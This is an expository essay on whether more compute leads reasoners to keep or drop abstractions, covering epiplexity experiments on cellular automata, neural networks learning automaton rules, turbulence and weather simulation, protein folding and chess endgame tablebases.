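Wolfram expects bigger brains to use more abstractions. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a much larger brain might manage millions. It could have single words for things that people now need a phrase to describe, or that they rarely distinguish at all, such as the detailed patterns of clouds. Its language would then need less nesting of phrases, but would take longer to learn. With more pockets of reducibility to draw on, such a brain would have a more precise model of the world.

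This seems to contradict the argument from compute requirements, but it partly concerns a different resource. Wolfram imagines adding neurons while keeping the brain's basic structure, which turns a great deal of sensory input into a small stream of decisions. Such a brain would have more memory and parallel compute to store and compare regularities, but it couldn't perform many more steps in sequence, so it still couldn't simulate Rule 30 very far. A reasoner with much faster processors could perform those extra steps. The effect of extra compute on a reasoner's abstractions therefore depends partly on whether the compute is parallel or sequential.

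Extra compute can also be used to search for new abstractions, but exhaustive search soon requires too much of it. For an elementary automaton, going from blocks of four cells to blocks of five multiplies the work of testing every two-colour projection by up to about 500,000, so a thousandfold increase in compute isn't enough. Finding many more abstractions would require better methods, such as the one Israeli and Goldenfeld used for larger blocks.

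A reasoner could also keep its abstractions and use simulation for questions those abstractions can't answer. Wolfram points out that people and language models already do this when they hand a long computation to a computer. Someone who uses a computer to find the colour of a cell in Rule 30's centre column still uses the concept of a planet. Extra compute used this way lets a reasoner answer more questions without giving up any concepts. Experiments on trained networks can test whether learning systems use extra compute this way.

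## What trained networks learn when simulation becomes affordable

A neural network in training can lower its error by simulating a process step by step, or by learning regularities that let it skip some steps. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave networks different amounts of compute and measured how much structure they learned from cellular automata. For one rule, the amount of structure learned rose with compute and then dropped abruptly, probably because a network had learned to run the rule.

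### Structure and randomness

Their measure applies to a bounded observer, a predictor with a fixed limit on compute. The observer's model of some data is a program that gives a probability to every possible outcome. Recording an outcome to which the program gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 costs three bits and a certain one costs nothing. The program itself also takes up bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest value of

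|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data and E is the average over the data the process could produce. The two parts of this smallest total have separate names:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best program. It measures the structure the observer has to learn.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the cost of recording whatever the best program fails to predict.

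An example with made-up numbers shows how compute affects epiplexity and entropy. Suppose the data are a million cells of an automaton. A 1,000-bit program that gives every cell an even chance of being black needs one more bit to encode each cell, for a total of 1,001,000 bits. A 50,000-bit program that recognises common patterns might need only 0.3 bits a cell, for a total of 350,000. If no program with a lower total runs within the time limit, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the entropy is 300,000. A higher limit might allow a 2,000-bit program that runs the automaton's rule. This program predicts every cell with certainty, so the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits and the entropy to zero.

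More time can never increase the total, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the epiplexity can go up or down, and its change roughly indicates whether a reasoner with more compute has more or fewer regularities to learn.

Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, since a tiny program that treats all sequences as equally likely predicts them as well as any other. Finzi and colleagues proved that, like coin tosses, the output of a cryptographic random number generator has near-maximal entropy and nearly constant epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

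### Estimating both from training curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues searched among trained transformers. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to record each new piece of data, and it usually falls during training. The easier way to estimate epiplexity is to take the area between the loss curve and its final level:

|P| ≈ Σᵢ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)).

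Here Zᵢ is the i-th training example, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the final network. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the area is zero. A very simple pattern makes the loss fall at once, which also gives a small area. A long, slow decline gives a large area. The final loss, scaled up to the size of the test data, gives the entropy.

This estimate may not match the length of any real program. A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on examples generated by the first network, the teacher. Each step requires recording only enough information to correct the student's predictions to the teacher's, and anyone with the full record can replay the training and rebuild the student. The area method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. For the automata, the team trained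 both teachers and students.

The time limit covers training as well as use. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it on a test set takes about 2N operations per token. For each budget, the team looked for the network with the smallest combined length of model and data.

### Three rules, 48 steps ahead

In the first experiment, transformers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The team ran each rule for 1,000 steps before taking a starting row, to get past the disorder of a random start. The networks had one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512. The test set contained 100 million cells, or about 1.6 million rows.

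The networks learned Rule 15 almost immediately. Under this rule, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour at every step. Two flips cancel out, so after 48 steps each cell has the colour that was originally 48 places to its left, and a network only has to copy it. Both the epiplexity and the entropy were low.

With Rule 30, the loss hardly changed. Entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero, as they would be for coin tosses. With Rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, leaving medium entropy and high epiplexity. Rule 54's particles and collisions fit in a small catalogue, and after 1,000 steps a row should consist mostly of particles and background.

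Each of these rules is a table of eight entries, so a program that runs Rule 30 doesn't need to be longer than one that runs Rule 15. The differences come from what the networks could do in one pass. Rule 30 itself can be learned, since a transformer learned to predict the result perfectly when the team asked for only eight steps.

### Jumping to the end or unrolling

The second experiment used only Rule 54, again on 64 cells but now over 64 steps. One group of networks predicted the final row directly. Others had to predict 2, 4, 8 or 16 rows in sequence, ending with the final row, and could read each row before predicting the next. Finzi and colleagues trained networks with widths from 16 to 128 and depths from 1 to 32 layers, and again tested them on 100 million final-row cells.

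Only the version with 16 rows ever beat direct prediction. It moves forward four steps at a time, so each cell depends on nine cells of the earlier row, which have 512 possible colourings. With eight rows, each jump covers eight steps, so each cell depends on 17 cells, which have 131,072 possible colourings. The paper similarly explains that with few intermediate rows, each jump is still long, and the work saved is less than the work of writing the extra rows.

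An unrolling network needs 8.5 times as much compute as a direct network of the same size, because it handles 1,088 tokens per example while the direct network handles 128 (64 for the starting row and 64 for the answer). The largest networks had roughly 6 million parameters. By the paper's rule for estimating compute, running one on the test set takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations for direct prediction and 2 × 10¹⁶ for unrolling, excluding training.

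At low budgets, the direct networks did better. As compute increased, their total length fell while their epiplexity rose, which the paper attributes to networks learning to recognise more kinds of moving pattern and more of their interactions. At a certain budget, the unrolling network suddenly became the better choice. The total length and the epiplexity both dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly. The epiplexity of the direct networks also fell eventually, even though they did not write intermediate rows.

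In this case, networks given more compute first learned more regularities and then no longer needed them, as the argument about compute predicts. But the training data for the unrolling networks included the correct intermediate rows. The experiment therefore shows that networks can switch to simulation when trained on the steps, but not that they would discover it from the starting and final rows alone.

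An ordinary program can run Rule 54 for 64 steps on 64 cells in 4,096 cell updates, and process the whole test set in about 6.4 billion. Even the smallest direct network, with some 3,000 parameters, needs about a trillion operations for the same test set. The formal definition of epiplexity allows any program, so by that definition the short simulator should have won at every budget in the experiment. The same is true of Rule 30 in the first experiment, where the later rows were unpredictable only for the transformers. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one type of network as a possible source of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but here it determines the result. The small networks lacked either enough sequential steps or training that taught them to use the steps they had.

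Using 64 steps on 64 cells also makes some rows easy to predict. If the ends of the row join up, as they do in the paper's sample code for one step, a particle moving one cell per step is back where it started after 64 steps. The background also returns to its starting state, because it repeats every four steps. A direct network could therefore predict any row without collisions by copying it, so the structure it had to learn was mostly in the collisions.

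### A definition of emergence

Finzi and colleagues turned this pattern into a definition of emergence. Bedau had called a property weakly emergent if no one can derive it without simulation. The new definition compares two observers with time limits T₁ and T₂, where T₁/T₂ approaches zero as the system grows.

Let X be a random starting state of n cells, Φ(X) the state one step later and Φᵏ(X) the state after k steps, where k may depend on n. Both observers see the starting state. The system is epiplexity-emergent if, for some choice of T₁, T₂ and k,

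S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) stays within fixed bounds as n grows, and

S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X) grows without limit.

The two observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with fewer computational resources needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference keeps growing with the size of the system.

The main example is the Game of Life. Both observers can apply the rule once. The one with more compute can predict k steps by repeating it, while the one with less compute has to recognise blocks, oscillators, gliders and guns and know how they interact. A larger board has room for more kinds of pattern, so the program used by the observer with less compute should grow with the board.

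Nobody has proved this. Finzi and colleagues expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the behaviour, so a proof would have to depend on details of this particular rule. They proved a much more modest result: if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length.

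The Rule 54 experiment is offered as evidence that some systems meet the definition, but it used only one row length and one number of steps, so it couldn't show a difference that grows without limit. Rule 54 may also be a poor candidate, because a program that lists its particles and their collisions is as long for a row of a million cells as for a row of 64. The difference would keep growing only if the observer with less computing power didn't have time to work through the collisions one by one and had to memorise the results of longer and longer sequences of them.

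### More compute on natural data

Finzi and colleagues warn against generalising from the drop. They say brute-force solutions are rarely feasible, and they expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data, not less, at budgets that aren't extraordinarily high.

They support this with a general argument about training. If larger networks learn more from each example, and increasing either the network or the training data alone brings diminishing returns, then the best network size and the best amount of training data both grow with the compute budget, and epiplexity typically grows too. Using published measurements of how language models improve with size, they calculate that at small budgets the epiplexity of text grows in proportion to T^0.19, where T is the compute budget. A thousand times more compute would extract about 3.7 times as much structure. For a fixed amount of text,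 the growth eventually levels off.

This argument can't rule out a later drop, because it assumes smooth improvement from the start. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may fail where performance jumps suddenly, as it did with Rule 54. It also accepts that a far shorter program might exist for natural data, which would simulate the laws of physics that produced the data. It sets this program aside because no physically possible observer would have the resources to run it.

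The caveat therefore depends on an estimate of the resources simulation requires, and for text or photographs that estimate is hard to dispute. The caveat is weaker for artificial worlds, such as a computer game, where the whole rule fits in a short program that an ordinary computer can run. There, a learning system could plausibly need fewer resources to run the rule than to use the regularities.

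### Whether networks find the rule

A network may be able to compute a rule and still have trouble learning it, as early work on the Game of Life found. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) showed that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of a grid, can represent any cellular automaton. Springer and Kenyon's *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) reported that training has trouble finding even this one fixed rule. Part of the difficulty may be that a dead cell comes alive with three live neighbours but not with two or four, so the network has to learn a response that rises and then falls. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) argues that a different activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, makes a single step of the game much easier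 to learn.

Learning an unknown rule from examples is harder. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used an 8-by-8 board whose edges wrap around and a family of 262,144 rules like the Game of Life. A network saw eight successive boards and had to produce the next eight. They counted an answer as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right, so a network that got each cell right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would still fail about two times in five.

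On rules that the networks had not met in training, the results were:

| Network | Parameters | Exact continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 116,000 | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 166,000 | 25.8% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 925,000 | 85.6% |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 2.87 million | 37.3% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6.58 million | 52.7% |
| Transformer that pairs each situation with its outcome | 2,600 | 100% |

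The convolutional network got 96.3 per cent of the cells right, so it had learned much about how such boards usually develop, but it had not reliably worked out the rule. Making the transformers larger didn't consistently help. The tiny network in the last row succeeded because its design stores the states of each cell and its neighbours together with the cell's next state. All four of these larger transformers were exact on the Game of Life itself, which they could learn in advance.

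These results count against the idea that a learning system switches to simulation as soon as it has enough compute. The rule fits in a network with 2,600 parameters, yet a network more than two thousand times larger missed it in nearly half the tests. Guo and Liu conclude that the right structure makes a network reliable, not that it makes new predictions possible.

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) measured how many layers a network needs to apply the rule several times in one pass. Networks needed at least two layers to predict one step ahead, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four. Giving the network space to hold the intermediate rows didn't remove this requirement. At that rate, predicting 48 steps directly would take well over a hundred layers, so it is unsurprising that nine-layer networks made no progress on Rule 30.

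*Beyond Memorization* gives some evidence that networks can learn to simulate step by step without seeing the intermediate rows. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers extended accurate prediction to three steps ahead. Letting the network repeat its layers a variable number of times added about one step.

The same study turned the task into a game for large language models. Friends around a table raise or lower their hands each round according to a hidden rule that depends on their neighbours. With seven players and five rounds to learn from, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, predicted the next round correctly 72 per cent of the time and the fourth round ahead 69 per cent of the time. The small difference suggests that it made most of its mistakes in inferring the rule and few in applying it repeatedly. With 20 players and a rule that depended on more neighbours,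 none of the models tested reached 10 per cent.

### Looking inside the networks

Finzi and colleagues used training curves to infer what their networks had learned. If they are right, inspecting the direct network should reveal parts that detect each kind of particle and others that encode where it will go and what a collision will produce. The unrolling network should contain one small computation that it uses sixteen times.

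Even then, the network might not be using Rule 54's table. Over four steps, the background returns to its original position and a moving particle shifts by four cells. A network could therefore advance each row by copying the background and moving the particles, and look up only the collisions. Its training curve might look much like that of a network that applies the rule cell by cell.

In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict automata one step at a time, with rules that changed from one example to the next. To predict a cell, the first layer collects the colours of nearby cells in the previous row. The second layer finds earlier places where the same three colours occurred together and copies what came next. The networks almost perfectly continued automata whose rules they had never seen, including Rule 110.

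The weights of such a network contain a general method for looking up how each three-cell pattern was updated in the example rows. They store neither Rule 110 itself nor a catalogue of its particles, because the rule is in the examples. The method works for both chaotic and orderly rules because there are only eight three-cell patterns to look up.

That kind of method may be useful well beyond automata. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models first on automata, with a different hidden rule in every sequence, and then on ordinary text. The early training improved the models' later predictions of text by up to 6 per cent, and most of the benefit came through the attention layers, which select the earlier tokens relevant to each prediction. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) trained each model on a single rule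 and found that models trained on rules that mix order and disorder did best on later tasks. Models trained on simpler rules often learned a trivial solution that used only the current row.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) found a network that did contain the rule. He trained two-layer transformers on Rule 150, in which a cell's new colour is the XOR of all three cells above it, but hid the correct result for one of the eight patterns. A network that guessed from similar patterns would always be wrong, because changing any one cell reverses the answer. The networks could learn the hidden result only through its effect on later steps. They predicted four steps in succession, and a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells that did count towards the training score.

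Only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing entry at first, but with longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 did. Gray showed that two networks with perfect scores computed XOR, and that the answer became readable only after the second layer. When he trained ten networks on single steps of a related, wider rule, none recovered its hidden entries. Unrolling thus made long predictions possible and also supplied the evidence for part of the rule.

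Some networks that pass their data through the same layers several times also reuse one computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied such networks on a task of following a chain of links between facts. After each pass, the next item in the chain was readable inside the network. The same circuit worked for chains of 15 links, although the training chains had at most 12.

Seeing which cells a network attends to is not enough to tell these possibilities apart, so *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) used interventions. Its networks continued number sequences in which each term depends on the two before it. The researchers replaced the early terms with random numbers, leaving a short stretch at the end that followed one rule. The networks still continued that stretch correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, so they were applying the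 rule to recent terms instead of recognising the sequence from its opening.

A similar intervention could test whether a network that jumps 64 steps of Rule 54 has learned a catalogue of particles and collisions. One could move one particle in the starting row so that it meets a different partner, in an arrangement absent from the training data. The network should still predict the result if it has learned the catalogue, but not if it has memorised common rows.

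## Simulation against learned shortcuts in fluids, weather, proteins and chess

An ordinary computer can simulate a cellular automaton exactly, but not the air around a wing, the weather or a folding protein. People who predict these things have had to choose which details to calculate and which to replace with a formula. Computers have become vastly faster over the past half-century, and these fields show how people used the extra compute. Chess endgames are a useful comparison because the calculation there is complete.

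### Averages and eddies

Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, the smallest of them less than a millimetre across. An engineer designing a wing usually wants only the average forces on it, so the natural abstraction is to average the flow over time and leave out the eddies. But the averages don't follow an exact rule of their own. The Navier–Stokes equations contain products of velocities. If u = U + u′ and v = V + v′, where U and V are averages and u′ and v′ are the fluctuations around them, then

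average of uv = UV + average of u′v′.

The last term is the momentum that the eddies carry. U and V don't determine it, so engineers estimate it with a turbulence model, a formula whose constants they fit to experiments. Many of these formulas treat the eddies as if they made the air more viscous.

With more compute, engineers can calculate some of the eddies instead. Large-eddy simulation calculates the eddies bigger than the grid cells and uses a formula for the rest. Direct simulation uses a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies, so it needs no turbulence model. Detached-eddy simulation keeps the averages along the aircraft's surface and calculates large eddies where the flow has broken away from it.

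Spalart (2000), in *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations*, estimated what each method would need for a complete airliner or car:

| Method | Reliance on fitted formulas | Grid points | Time steps | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged flow | Strong | 10⁷ | 1,000 | 1990 |
| Detached-eddy simulation | Strong | 10⁸ | 10,000 | 2000 |
| Large-eddy simulation | Weak | 3 × 10¹¹ | 5 million | 2045 |
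| Direct simulation | None | 10¹⁶ | 50 million | 2080 |

The dates are for a first demonstration on a leading computer, and everyday industrial use would come later. Direct simulation takes about fifty trillion times as many updates as averaging, counting updates as grid points multiplied by time steps. These are rough figures. Spalart (2012) raised the estimate for direct simulation of a Boeing wing to 10²⁰ grid points but still gave 2080 as the date.

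A fluid simulation can be accurate without calculating every eddy, as long as it calculates the important ones. Spalart's 2012 slides compare predictions of the drag on a circular cylinder, for which experiments give a coefficient between 1.15 and 1.25. A steady averaged calculation gives 0.78. Letting the flow vary in time, but only in two dimensions, gives 1.73. Adding the third dimension gives 1.24. This version still uses an averaged model for the small motions, but it gets the drag right because it calculates the large vortices behind the cylinder.

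### Why direct simulation costs so much

The cost depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L is the size of the object and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The cost of direct simulation grows roughly as Re³, for the following reasons:

1. The largest eddies have size L and speed U, and they break up into smaller ones in a time of about L/U. Their energy per unit mass is about U², so energy passes to smaller eddies at a rate ε of about U³/L.
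2. Viscosity turns this energy into heat in the smallest eddies. The only length one can form from ε and ν is η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), which sets the size of those eddies. Substituting for ε gives L/η = Re^(3/4).
3. The grid cells have to be about as small as η in all three directions, so there are about (Re^(3/4))³ = Re^(9/4) of them.
4. The fluid shouldn't cross more than about one cell per time step. Following it over the distance L therefore takes about L/η = Re^(3/4) steps.
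5. The total number of updates is Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³.

This is the same growth as for a three-dimensional cellular automaton, where predicting k steps ahead takes about k⁴ updates. Here k is L/η, which grows as Re^(3/4), so k⁴ grows as Re³.

*Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016) applies the cube rule to two liquids meeting in a small channel, and notes that such simulations are demanding even at Reynolds numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. At 10,000, the rule gives a billion cells and 1,000 steps, or a trillion updates. *HPC Requirements of Hi-Fi Flow Simulations for Aerodynamic Applications* (2020) puts the Reynolds number of aircraft in flight between 10⁷ and 10⁸. At 10⁷, the rule gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ cells and 180,000 steps, or 10²¹ updates. The aircraft's Reynolds number is a thousand times that of the laboratory flow, so simulating it takes a billion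 times as many updates. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take sixty years to make up the difference.

The cube is only approximate for a wing, where the smallest eddies are concentrated in a thin layer next to the surface. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) calculates the exponent for a flat plate, using a grid that gets coarser away from the surface. The exponent is 2.91 for direct simulation and 2.72 for large-eddy simulation that calculates the flow down to the surface. If the large-eddy simulation uses a formula for the flow nearest the surface, the exponent falls to 1.14. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number then multiplies the computation by about 14, compared with about 520 without the formula and about 810 for direct simulation.

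One abstraction accounts for most of the saving. The formula relies on the law of the wall, which holds that near a smooth surface, the flow's average speed grows with the logarithm of the distance from the surface. Spalart predicted in 2000 that this law would be particularly hard to do without.

### What aircraft engineers kept

Large-eddy simulation of aircraft arrived well before 2045. In *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (2021), Goc, Lehmkuhl and colleagues simulated a model airliner in its landing configuration in less than a day. At the angle that gives maximum lift, their error in the lift coefficient was at most 0.03, about as large as the variation between repeated wind-tunnel measurements. More than thirty groups had earlier predicted the lift of the same model, mostly with averaged methods. Their results agreed at small angles but varied widely near maximum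 lift, where the flow starts to break away from the wing.

The simulations arrived early partly because graphics processors made computing cheaper, and partly because calculating the total force on an aircraft takes less detail than engineers had assumed. Goc and colleagues also kept the law of the wall, a formula for the flow near the surface, and dropped only the averaged model for the large eddies.

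Averaged methods remain attractive where they work because they need less computation. In *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024), a steady averaged calculation for one aircraft model took about 32,000 core-hours. A version of detached-eddy simulation took about 320,000, but gave a significantly better picture of the flow near maximum lift.

*General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) replaces the traditional near-wall formula with one learned from data and tests it in a simulation of an aircraft on a grid of 35 million cells. The results depended heavily on which formula the simulation used for small eddies. The simulation still uses both abstractions, and errors in one affect how well the other works.

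Direct simulations have become very large, but not large enough for an aircraft. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026) describes a run with 32,768 grid points in each direction, or 35 trillion in total, in a cube with no walls. *Turbulence simulations at grid resolution up to 32768^3 enabled by Exascale computing* bases the run's Reynolds number of 2,500 on an intermediate length called the Taylor scale. Based on the largest eddies, the number would be several hundred thousand, still well below an aircraft's. A simulation of rocket exhaust has since used over 100 trillion points, according to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Reports Largest CFD Simulation Achieved on Frontier* (2025), but that is only a hundredth of Spalart's original estimate for an airliner.

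The researchers who ran the cube simulation used it to test theories of turbulence, not to replace them. Many of the classical scaling laws held up, including the prediction that the average rate at which turbulence turns motion into heat barely depends on viscosity at high Reynolds numbers. The rare, violent fluctuations needed larger corrections than researchers had commonly assumed. P. K. Yeung, who led the project, describes the aim as finding probability distributions rather than exact outcomes.

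Even direct simulation treats air as a continuous substance with density, pressure and viscosity. A cubic centimetre of air at sea level contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, thousands of times the number of grid points in Spalart's original estimate for a whole airliner.

### Computing the storms

Weather and climate models also divide a fluid into cells. The rising air in a thunderstorm is typically a few kilometres across, so a model with cells 40 kilometres wide can't represent it. Instead, the model uses a formula to estimate how much heat and moisture storms carry upwards, and how much rain falls, from the average conditions in a cell. With cells a few kilometres wide or less, modellers can switch this formula off and let the equations of motion produce the storms.

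Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number if the number of vertical layers stays the same. The time steps also have to be about half as long, so the total amount of computation is eight times higher. Going from 10 kilometres to 1.25 takes three halvings, and so about 500 times as much computation.

Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, simulated the atmosphere, land, ocean and carbon cycle together on a global grid with 1.25-kilometre spacing. On 20,480 processors of the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, the model simulated 145.7 days per day. They measured this speed over three simulated hours and planned a run of 13 months. At the same speed, simulating thirty years would take about 75 days on most of the machine.

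An earlier American model of the atmosphere and land, SCREAM, reached 458 simulated days per day with 3.25-kilometre spacing on most of the Frontier supercomputer. By the cube rule, it would have reached 26 simulated days per day at 1.25 kilometres. A Japanese model has run at 0.22 kilometres, which by the same rule takes about 180 times as much computation as running at 1.25 kilometres.

Klocke and colleagues point out that a coarse model is more complicated than a fine one, because it needs formulas for many processes that a fine model can calculate directly. These formulas interact, which makes them hard to test separately. The simplification from a coarse model to a fine one resembles the drop in epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues found with Rule 54, where a short rule applied many times replaced a longer list of regularities.

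But kilometre-scale models keep other abstractions. They still use formulas for droplets and small-scale turbulence, because raindrops form and collide on scales of a millimetre or less, and even going from one-kilometre cells to one-metre cells would take at least a billion times as much computation. The model that Klocke and colleagues ran also represents the world's vegetation with at most eleven types of plant and the soil with five layers. Smaller grid cells don't help with this, because forests have no governing equations comparable to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

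Researchers also use abstractions to interpret the output of simulations. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) examines thirty-year global runs from two models with grid spacings of about 9 and 10 kilometres, one of which uses fewer approximate formulas. The classification sorts places into climate types, such as desert and tundra, by their monthly temperatures and rainfall. Wladimir Köppen published the first version in 1884. Even with a finer grid, a reader who wants to know whether a region will become a desert needs a classification like this one.

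### Forecasting without the equations

Weather forecasters began to replace simulation with neural networks while climate modellers were still moving from formulas to simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physical model, the IFS, and a learned model, AIFS, which doesn't solve the equations of motion.

According to *MAUSAM* (2025), AIFS was first trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2018, and then on ECMWF's more recent records. It uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The model that Klocke and colleagues used takes 75-second steps at 10-kilometre spacing, or 11,520 steps in ten days. AIFS also uses a coarser grid than the IFS, which has 9-kilometre spacing. Each step of the network involves a lot of arithmetic, but the whole forecast still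 takes a small fraction of the computation that a physical simulation needs.

*AIFS* (2024) reports that the first version was less accurate than the IFS one day ahead but more accurate at longer ranges. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that a revised version gains 12 to 24 hours of skill in the medium range, so its six-day forecast is about as accurate as the physical model's forecast for five to five and a half days. For daily rainfall, the gain is about a day.

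Wolfram gave "will it rain tomorrow?" as an example of a question that might not fall in a pocket of reducibility, in which case forecasters would have to compute the answer explicitly. The network now predicts rain several days ahead better than ECMWF's explicit computation does.

The IFS is itself an approximation with many fitted formulas, so a network can beat it without matching an exact simulation, and AIFS's success doesn't show that the atmosphere is reducible. AIFS replaces the physical equations for moving the weather forward in time, but it still depends on the physical model. Its training data, ERA5, combines old observations with a simulation that fills in the gaps, and every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that the IFS helps to produce.

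Learned weather models trained to minimise squared error produce forecasts that look too smooth and tend to underestimate the most intense winds. This is because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of all the outcomes that are still possible. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average is light rain in both places, which won't happen. The smoothing gets worse at longer ranges, because chaos makes more outcomes possible.

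Learned weather models can also fail on unprecedented events. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of a different weather network, which then failed to predict the strength of category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could partly apply what it had learned from those in another. A physical model uses the same equations for a record storm as for a weak one, although its approximate formulas may also fail for record storms.

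### Folding proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Molecular dynamics simulates folding in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, calculating the force on every atom and moving the atoms accordingly at each step. Many proteins take milliseconds or longer to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps.

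Those steps have to run in order, so this is a problem of serial compute. D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose supercomputer, Anton, to make each step as fast as possible. In 2010 its researchers reported simulating about a millisecond of a small protein's motion, roughly a hundred times longer than earlier simulations. A year later they reported simulations in which twelve small, fast-folding proteins folded, mostly into shapes close to those seen in experiments.

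These simulations rely on abstractions too. They treat each atom as a ball with a fixed electric charge and each chemical bond as something like a spring, and they leave out the electrons that produce the forces. Simulating the electrons exactly would require the exponential amount of computation that Wentworth described for quantum systems.

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids without simulating how it folds. In a blind test in 2020, many of the second version's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. That version had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures. It also compares the protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact, because a change in one has to fit the other.

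A shortcut like this is possible because the final shape usually doesn't depend on the route. A typical small protein reaches the same shape from many different starting positions, so the differences between them disappear. In Rule 30, by contrast, a change to a single cell keeps spreading. Evolution also favours proteins that fold reliably, so the proteins in living things are much easier to predict than the full range of possible chains.

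Wolfram thinks networks like AlphaFold work partly by matching pieces of a protein to training examples and joining them together. He thinks they have probably also found pockets of reducibility that people didn't know about. In his examples, the predictions agree well with experiments for simple structures and often less well for complicated ones. He doubts that a network would do as well on random sequences, especially if they contain surprises.

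He also suspects that the success partly reflects human standards, because people care about a protein's general shape and not the exact position of every atom. I think this explains less than he suggests, because AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2020 test was high even by standards that don't depend on what people care about. The test compared the predicted and measured positions of atoms, and for a typical protein AlphaFold placed most of the main chain to within about the width of an atom.

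Some questions still depend on how a protein changes over time. A predicted shape doesn't show how fast a protein folds, which intermediate forms it passes through or where it can misfold and start to clump with other copies. Nor does it show how long a drug stays attached or how a channel in a cell membrane opens. Neural networks are starting to predict more than a single shape. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers trained partly on molecular dynamics simulations, generates the range of shapes a protein moves between and estimates how common each one is. It doesn't give the order or speed of the changes, so researchers who want those still have to run a simulation or an experiment.

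### Perfect play in chess

For chess positions with few pieces left, computers have calculated perfect play exhaustively. *Road to Perfection* (2021) describes what these endgame tables contain: the result of each position if both players make no mistakes, the best moves, and a measure of the distance to the end, such as the number of half-moves until mate. A program can build a table by working backwards:

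1. List every possible position with a given set of pieces, and mark those in which the player to move has been checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

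Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first.

The tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo took five months to generate one version on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once and had more than a terabyte of memory. The results take up about a third of a bit per position, or less than 20 terabytes in total. If wins, draws and losses were equally common and followed no pattern, each position would need about 1.6 bits. The results therefore contain a lot of regularity, but a player can't use a compressed file at the board.

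ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases* gives the longest known wins. With seven pieces, perfect play from one position leads to mate in 549 moves. For eight pieces without pawns, Marc Bourzutschky found a win that takes 584 moves, counting only until the position is clearly won. Many of these wins would be draws in an ordinary tournament, where a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

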